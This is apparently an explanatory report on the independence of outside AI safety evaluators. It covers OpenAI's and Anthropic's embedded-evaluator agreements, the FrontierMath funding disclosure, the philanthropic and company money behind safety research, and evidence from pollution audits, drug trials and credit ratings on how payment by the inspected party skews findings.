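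Some information may never reach Apollo. OpenAI approves in advance which employees can talk with the evaluators. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer worried about her manager's decision may well keep quiet once she knows this. No attestation is refused in such a case, so Apollo has nothing to disclose, and a reader could not tell that anything was missing.

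### The complaint about narrow access

When OpenAI announced its programme, many safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of Altman's promise. Von Arx said that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She added that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

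The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI did not keep Altman's promise. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no reason to understate that access. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that the partners are credible, the investigations are valuable, and OpenAI did all of this voluntarily. He hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

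OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under review. OpenAI also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. A narrow scope has advantages, since six people with four months may reach a firmer result by examining four defined claims than by investigating a large company without set limits.

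A narrow scope is a problem because the company helps to set it. OpenAI's existing tests presumably cover the failures its staff expect, and an evaluator confined to selected records will have difficulty finding a failure that nobody expected. Slack messages matter here because they could show that staff noticed a warning and dismissed it, which a finished safety document would be unlikely to mention. They would also be full of trade secrets and private remarks, so unrestricted access is a lot to ask, but a company could open only the channels where staff discuss monitoring alerts.

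Trade secrets are the companies' most serious defence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Apollo's first report will probably face this problem. To show whether training encouraged subversion, Apollo would want to describe the tasks a model practised and how OpenAI rewarded its answers, but that description would also be valuable to competitors. Apollo can publish its conclusion, but OpenAI may ask it to remove the supporting evidence. Readers would then have to trust the conclusion and would have only Apollo's account of how much the redactions mattered.

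The overlap is a good reason for some redaction, but not for a rule covering all non-public information. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so such a rule lets a company withhold an embarrassing lapse in monitoring as easily as a training method, unless another clause forbids it. Apollo has a clause that bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's announcement mentions no equivalent.

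OpenAI's other defence was that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that its pilots will help establish good practice. Anthropic had likewise said in September that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. No regulator or industry body had set binding rules, but when OpenAI replied, the Forum's letter had been public for two months, and the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, for longer. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. OpenAI was free to adopt the letter's conditions or explain which ones it rejected.

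Other critics doubt that even generous access solves the problem. Some warned of conflicts of interest in Anthropic's arrangement, citing the troubles of the auditing industry, and called for stronger government regulation, 凤凰网 reported. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Tests done inside a company are hard to repeat because outsiders cannot rerun them on a model version that the company does not share. Hugging Face may soon face this problem, as it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

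### How the agreements compare with the letter

METR and Transluce come closest to the independence the signatories asked for. Neither takes payment from the company it is evaluating, although Transluce relies on OpenAI for compute. Accenture doesn't qualify because it has a joint business group with Anthropic, and the letter rules out evaluators that have other significant business with frontier companies. Apollo could develop a similar conflict if OpenAI bought its monitoring product. Goodfire is hard to describe as independent while its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

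OpenAI has embedded several organisations, as the letter recommends, but its first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four is assigned to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's evaluators have a wider range of expertise, since SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Accenture knows how businesses use AI. It is unclear how much of that range embedded work will cover.

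Access at Anthropic is close to the letter's standard, at least for METR, whose six staff can use roughly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of that standard but offer more than the company's earlier invited tests. Transluce's six weeks exceed the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommended as a minimum for most tests, though the period starts in early December and includes Christmas and New Year.

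The record on openness is mixed. Transluce and Apollo have both published important limits on their own work, which many invited testers could not do under OpenAI's older non-disclosure terms. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the board committee, much as the signatories wanted. However, a ban on all results about internal-only models and a right to redact any non-public information both go far beyond the interests the letter would protect. OpenAI has that redaction right over Transluce's report, and Anthropic had it over METR's in November.

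Protection against retaliation has changed the least. Transluce's announcement contains no promise that OpenAI will not sue over an unflattering report or exclude Transluce's staff from later work. Transluce takes no fees that OpenAI could withhold, but OpenAI can decide how much access to give it next time. The two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be finishing its first report on OpenAI's tests while negotiating with OpenAI over the terms of the second.

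## Who pays for outside safety research

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI employees supplied 6 percent of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees supplied 32 percent, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted personal gifts, and neither company donated. An evaluator can therefore refuse all fees and still get more than a third of its income from people whose wealth depends partly on the companies it examines.

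Outside researchers get their money from company grants, fees for evaluations, and donations from philanthropists, several of whom have invested in AI developers.

### Grants from the companies

Frontier developers jointly fund outside safety research through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports. The fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a few philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to punish a researcher for an unwelcome result, but it offers less protection if the result embarrasses all the companies.

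OpenAI also ran its own grant programme, which in December 2023 offered $10 million, partly from Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing. Company grants can end for reasons unrelated to the research, and OpenAI dissolved the team behind this programme five months after announcing it.

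Recent sums are much larger. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 it would give $200 million towards an economic framework for workers displaced by AI, starting with research on the problems that AI adoption creates. A critic told the magazine that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies. She has a point, because Anthropic would gain from a finding that job losses will be modest, and governments will use such findings to decide what to tax or restrict.

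The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of donors, estimates that it will give about $250 million in 2026. The estimate is a guess based on $130 million in grants already announced and a plan to spend $1 billion on all causes. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's work on AI risks, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so research that damages OpenAI also leaves the foundation with less money to fund research. Under its policy, Transluce treats the foundation as an AI developer because largely the same people govern the foundation and OpenAI.

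### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the best-known tests of its own models. Epoch AI released this set of original mathematics problems in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the leading models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems. The paper introducing the test did not at first mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 percent, and Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper the same day.

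Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. It told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it did not name the company. After someone complained about this on LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

He also said that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions and had verbally promised not to train on them. Epoch AI then published fuller terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 so that it could check results independently.

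Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 percent, lower than the figure OpenAI had reported earlier. The gap may be because OpenAI used a different version of the model, more computing per question and a smaller set of problems. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. If it knows which kinds of problem are coming, it can train its model on similar ones or choose the version that does best. OpenAI's rivals did not have the same opportunity.

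Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would see their work. Such disclosure lets mathematicians decline to contribute and lets readers discount a score, but it does not change who owns the problems. The money produced a test that researchers used for the next two years. The damage came mainly from the secrecy, and Epoch AI could have refused to sign the contract unless that requirement was dropped.

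### Whether evaluators should charge

METR has become stricter about money over time. Barnes once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction of" a frontier company's employees, according to METR's *Why donate?*

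That wording does not mention former employees, who may still own shares. It also does not cover an Anthropic employee who gives to a pooled fund that supports METR, such as Longview Philanthropy's, without directing the gift to METR. METR may screen for both kinds of donation. Its free tokens are a bigger exception. Several companies had given METR continuing model access for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them, and Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

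Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and it refuses pay that depends on the outcome. Apart from these fees, it takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It has also received charitable funding, including a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*.

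FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, charges companies market rates where practical. It caps revenue from commercial developers, and from charities acting for them, at 10 percent of its total revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. It sometimes signs non-disclosure agreements that stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but says it will never sign away its freedom to comment on public ones. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

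In the table, a dash means that the published rules do not address the point. Apollo has published only part of its policy.

| Evaluator | Fees from developers | Gifts from developers' staff | Free computing or tokens | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Discloses conflicts it cannot remove |
| Transluce | May accept; no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Accepts | May accept, with disclosure | Publishes developers' and their staff's share of revenue each year |
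| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market price | — | — | No pay tied to results, no side grants or investments |
| FAR.AI | Charges market price where practical | — | — | 10 percent cap on developer revenue |

These rules cover different kinds of funding. Transluce would have easily met FAR.AI's cap in 2025 because it took no money from the companies, yet 38 percent of its revenue came from their staff. A company can end a contract with one decision but cannot easily order its employees to stop giving. Staff donations carry a different risk, since a fall in Anthropic's share price could make all the donors there poorer at once. Because Transluce is now examining OpenAI and received five times as much from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's staff, readers might worry about bias in either direction. Its policy requires it to disclose money from the company it examines and from that company's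 immediate competitors.

FAR.AI argues for charging developers because free work subsidises private companies. A donor who pays for an evaluation of Claude, for example, is covering a cost that Anthropic could easily pay. Apollo adds that it wants evaluation to grow into an industry like other established ones, few of which depend on donations. METR's rule leaves an evaluator more financially independent of developers, but only an evaluator that donors already admire can afford to follow it. If every evaluator did, the amount of outside testing would depend on how much foundations and governments were willing to give.

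A developer that pays an evaluator's fees can choose a more lenient evaluator next time, and none of these policies prevents that. Anthropic seems to agree that this is a problem. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company is paying Accenture directly to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better and does not yet exist.

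Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole probably meets that standard. Even if all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion went to Accenture over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Faculty, the much smaller business doing the work, could still come to depend on the contract. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a cap on fees would not address that tie.

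### Philanthropists with a stake in the companies

Most of the charitable money comes through Coefficient Giving, which advises donors on where to give and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient's employees choose most of its grants.

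Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its 2025 total in the bulletin, using a slightly different count, is $400 million, or 72 percent of the approximately $554 million from all the funders listed there. The bulletin's forecasts put that share at about 56 percent in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation's money arrives. These figures are rough, and some grants may be counted twice.

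A much smaller figure, $336 million, is cited as the amount this network has given to AI evaluators. It comes from an estimate, made around 2023, of Open Philanthropy's total giving to AI safety, most of which did not go to evaluators. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, uses it in one place for AI safety grants since 2017 and in another for grants to all causes since 2011. Coefficient has since committed more than $336 million in a single month.

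Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic's announcement also listed Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic, as investors. Macroscopic and three funders whose main backers invested in that round (Coefficient, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt Sciences) together supplied about 86 percent of the bulletin's 2025 total.

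Some funders of outside safety research invested in Anthropic in 2021, but that does not prove that profit motivates their grants in 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so they no longer profit from it personally. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though a higher share price would still give the nonprofit more to spend. Tallinn's grant priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, none of which an investor seeking only profit would want.

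He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI ranked Anthropic first but repeatedly lowered its score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The ranking could reflect merit or favouritism towards an investor in Anthropic, but favouritism would not easily explain the lower scores.

Holden Karnofsky is the best-known personal link. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he later served on OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported that, after leaving Open Philanthropy, he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's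 grants, but claimed that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence.

Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose certain close relationships. An earlier version of the policy, from Open Philanthropy, listed family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and required an update at least once a year. The people who approve a grant then take these ties into account. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, refusing every grant that involved a personal connection would mean missing some of the best opportunities. This is plausible in a field where a few hundred people know one another.

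The rules work well when a grantmaker's friend applies for money, but less well in Karnofsky's case, where the tie is to the company that the applicant will judge. A grantmaker who admires a former boss at Anthropic might have nothing to declare about an evaluator that is preparing a harsh report on Anthropic. The disclosures are also internal, so outsiders cannot check how often they change a decision. Coefficient has sped up its approvals, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, so the safeguard often depends on that person's judgement.

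Critics have begun to treat these funders and evaluators as a single network. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some evaluators had come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traced the funding and staff links of the AI Evaluator Forum's members. He asked how people would react if oil investors paid for charities that set up the inspectors of oil companies.

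He also applies METR's own test to the field. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in its assessment. Many outsiders probably would trust an evaluator less after seeing his diagrams. But a line between two names does not show how much money moved or whether anyone changed a finding. METR is also a weaker example of the pattern than Transluce because it bans company money.

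### The fortunes of Anthropic's staff

The financial links between AI companies and outside safety research will grow stronger if the companies sell shares to the public as planned. Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation far below the $2 trillion that Anthropic now expects. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI share sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Semafor expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this money.

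AI safety would receive only part of this money, but 1 percent of Ransohoff's figure is $3.7 billion, more than six times what the bulletin's funders gave in 2025. If even that much goes to AI safety, employees and founders of frontier developers could become the main funders of the research that evaluates those companies.

AI safety research suddenly lost a big donor in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. About $32 million a year in grants disappeared, and some recipients faced demands to return money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes one observer who expects no such demands over gifts of honestly earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry crashes. Even if money already given is safe, an evaluator with a five-year plan would still have to worry about next year's gifts, and might be uncomfortable publishing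 a report that could lower the share price.

### How money steers research without instructions

A funder can shape what the public learns even if it never reads a draft. Suppose a model has a fault that a quick test finds 30 percent of the time and a slow test finds 90 percent of the time. Ten laboratories use each test, and each laboratory publishes one honest study. On average, 3 of the quick studies and 9 of the slow ones find the fault, so 12 of the 20 studies report it. If a company then pays for 20 more quick studies, about 6 of those will find the fault. That brings the total to 18 of 40, so most of the published studies suggest that the model is fine.

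The researchers in this example did nothing wrong, and the company may not have either, since quick tests produce more papers for the money. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about philosophers who take AI companies' money, describes the same effect on arguments. When a company funds people who sincerely hold a view convenient to it, or who study real dangers from sources other than the company, inconvenient questions get less attention even if every article is sound. Disclosing the grant in each article helps readers judge that article, but it doesn't tell them which studies went unfunded.

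The essay also points out that charities influence the research they fund. It says that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities, has pushed scholars towards social justice, and that philosophers already publish far more criticism of AI than praise. If so, a few company grants might make the literature more balanced. That argument is weaker for safety evaluation, which mainly lacks people who can test the companies' claims.

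Coefficient has more influence than a foundation that waits for applications. It looks for gaps and recruits people to fill them, and its grantmakers want more specialised outside auditors, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The largest AI safety grant it has approved so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also encourages staff at frontier companies to leave and start projects. This can create useful outside evaluators quickly, but it means the same few dozen people decide which kinds of evaluator exist.

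The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety project that closed in 2026, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, so he had reason to be disappointed, and the project may have been weak. But his description of the incentive seems accurate, because a researcher who needs Coefficient's next grant will naturally describe the problem in Coefficient's terms.

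Funding for outside safety research can vary sharply from year to year. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Accounting exaggerates the drop, since a charity may record a multi-year grant in a single year. Coefficient has now recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, an average of about twelve times its 2024 spending per year. A group that grows that fast on one donor's money will struggle to replace that donor.

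### The case for company money

Defenders of company funding say it pays for work nobody else would support, and for a long time this was largely true. Few charities, for example, would have paid dozens of mathematicians to write the FrontierMath problems used to test AI models. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change as to AI safety.

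The argument has weakened somewhat since then. Coefficient said in 2026 that the main limit on its work was staff time, and that the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out. A well-regarded evaluator can now probably find money without asking a developer. Only developers can give it access to their unreleased models, but they can do so without paying it a fee.

Company money still matters for groups that the large donors pass over. Coefficient has said, for example, that Good Ventures is a poor fit for some conservative policy groups and that Coefficient was slow to expand its support for technical safety work. It describes its large share of the field as a problem, partly because other funders could correct its blind spots. Many of its best grantees want no more than a minority of their money from one source. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget,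 each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. A developer could supply that outside money, but the group would then have replaced some of its reliance on Coefficient with reliance on the developer.

### Several funders with similar interests

FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown's CSET and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI says having a variety of funders helps protect its independence.

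It does protect FAR.AI against one funder changing its mind, though how well depends on the amounts, which the announcement does not give. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares. If five funders each gave 20 percent, the sum would be 0.2, and dividing 1 by it gives five, the actual number of funders. If one gave 60 percent and the other four gave 10 percent each, the result would be

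1 ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5.

FAR.AI would then have five funders on paper but be about as exposed as a group with two or three equal ones.

Having a variety of funders gives much less protection against interests that the funders share. Moskovitz, Schmidt and Tallinn all invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. CSET has received money from Coefficient. The AI Safety Fund's money came from four developers, with help from Schmidt and Tallinn. Each of FAR.AI's five main supporters is therefore funded, directly or indirectly, by an AI company or an early investor in one.

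The funders have different aims. Tallinn funds efforts to restrict AI, while Schmidt Sciences also funds work that speeds up its development, so a finding that displeases one might please the other. FAR.AI could probably publish a harsh report on a single developer and keep most of its budget, but a report that made the whole industry look like a bad investment would put more of its funding at risk.

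METR's donors are more varied, and include some whose fortunes do not depend on how AI companies fare. Among them are the Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation with broad interests outside AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which spends public money. METR also has large backing through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists, as described in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Some of METR's other money comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it still gets some money from Anthropic's early investors, but it could lose all of them and still have these independent donors.

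## What payment by the inspected company did to findings in other fields

METR's ban on company money makes sense only if payment by the inspected company changes what an inspector reports. AI evaluation provides little direct evidence on this, because the field is young and has produced few reports to compare. Pollution control, medicine and finance have longer records, and in all three, findings have tended to favour whoever paid for them. It is harder to say how much of this comes from the payment itself.

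### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the study below chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimney and the waste pipe, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test whether different incentives would produce more accurate reports (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

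The system already had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate. Even so, the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on. Low audit prices may explain why. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the visits, samples and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

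The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
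4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules, so reported pollution could be compared with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, false reports were routine. Auditors reported that dust in boiler smoke was within the legal limit at 93 percent of plants, and between three-quarters of the limit and the limit at 73 percent. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that band and 59 percent over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a safe number than to measure a low one. Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the colleges' readings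 met the standard, compared with about 85 percent of the auditors'.

The new rules cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just under the dust limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

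The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings that met the standard barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10 percent of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the average fall, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1 percent of readings are capped.

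The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but the sample was too small to test how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, because reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have caused the jump. The evidence for the repeat measurements is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate, even at plants under the old rules.

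The experiment offers no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A flat fee from a pool does little good if factories can still shop for a lenient auditor, and without checks an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent numbers. Checks alone are weak too, because an auditor known for leniency still wins customers. This argument is convincing, but it is not experimental evidence, and people who cite Gujarat as proof that pooled payment works are claiming more than the experiment measured.

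### Sponsored trials and paid-for ratings

Medicine has far more data but no comparable experiment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

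In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
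| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for benefits and low for conclusions. The four papers on harms are too few to support a conclusion.

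Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random assignment, follow-up and the reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment, so poor methods do not explain the difference. Cochrane concludes that the standard checks miss an industry bias. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival, and a reviewer who checks only whether the trial was well run will find nothing wrong. Part of the gap could be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. The mismatch between conclusions and results in the last row is harder to excuse, because expecting a drug to work does not justify conclusions that do not match the results.

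Cochrane's search for papers ended in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 later company-funded trials, all highly cited. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by companies and in 80 percent of those that also had other funders. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary trials, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial that finds a treatment works.

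Finance offers a cleaner test of the effect of payment, because one large credit rating agency changed who paid it. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until 1974 Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings, while its rival Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's was the stricter of the two until it began charging issuers, when its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker borrowers, where a rater has most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

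Agencies paid by issuers are not always worse than those paid by investors. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Of the three, Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. This is compatible with the 1974 result, because a change of payer can make an agency more lenient than it was and still leave it better than a competitor with less skill or fewer staff.

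Issuers also influence ratings by choosing who gives them. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that already rated the issuer more favourably, and that issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after the sale. Bonds with inflated ratings later defaulted more often. The pattern was strongest among complex bonds, which are the hardest to rate. An issuer can therefore get a flattering rating even if every agency rates honestly, as long as the agencies disagree and the issuer can choose among them.

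### Bias in people who mean to be honest

Gujarat's auditors must often have known that they were inventing numbers. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that financial auditors more often deceive themselves. They call this "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressure that slants professionals' conclusions without their noticing. They wrote after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts.

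They describe how an auditor might slide into fraud over four years without ever deciding to commit it. In the first year, the auditor approves an accounting practice at the limit of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly past that limit, and the auditor can't object without admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are hiding the problem together.

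Psychology research gives this account fairly solid support. People give more weight to evidence for the conclusion they want, and experiments have found the same tendency in professional auditors. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party shifted people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective, so they apparently believed what they were saying.

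There is less evidence from real audits. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, whose paper is mainly a theory with a review of earlier research, concede that only indirect evidence links clients' power to hire and fire auditors with worse audits. Studies of whether consulting fees affect audits have found mixed results. By 1999, consulting and other non-audit work brought in 66 percent of the big accounting firms' revenue.

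At hearings in 2000, the accounting industry told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that this is like asking for proof that smoking caused one particular person's lung cancer. If bias is unconscious, no incriminating memo will exist. The lack of any known case in which an AI company bought a finding is therefore weak evidence that evaluations are unbiased. But the argument also means that critics can't infer bias from a payment alone and need to compare many reports.

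### What researchers have measured in AI

So far those comparisons mostly count researchers' ties to companies, the subjects they study, and their citations. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the public CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose research funding it could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies, a category that included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those 77 were 29 percent of all 267 professors.

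Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 of the 33 with enough information (97 percent) had at some point received company money, including as students, interns or consultants. Another 16 had too little on their websites to classify, so the true share is between 65 percent, if none of them had such a tie, and 98 percent, if all of them did. Abdalla and Abdalla recognise that an internship ten years ago is a much weaker tie than a current grant. They did not test whether any of these ties changed what the professors published.

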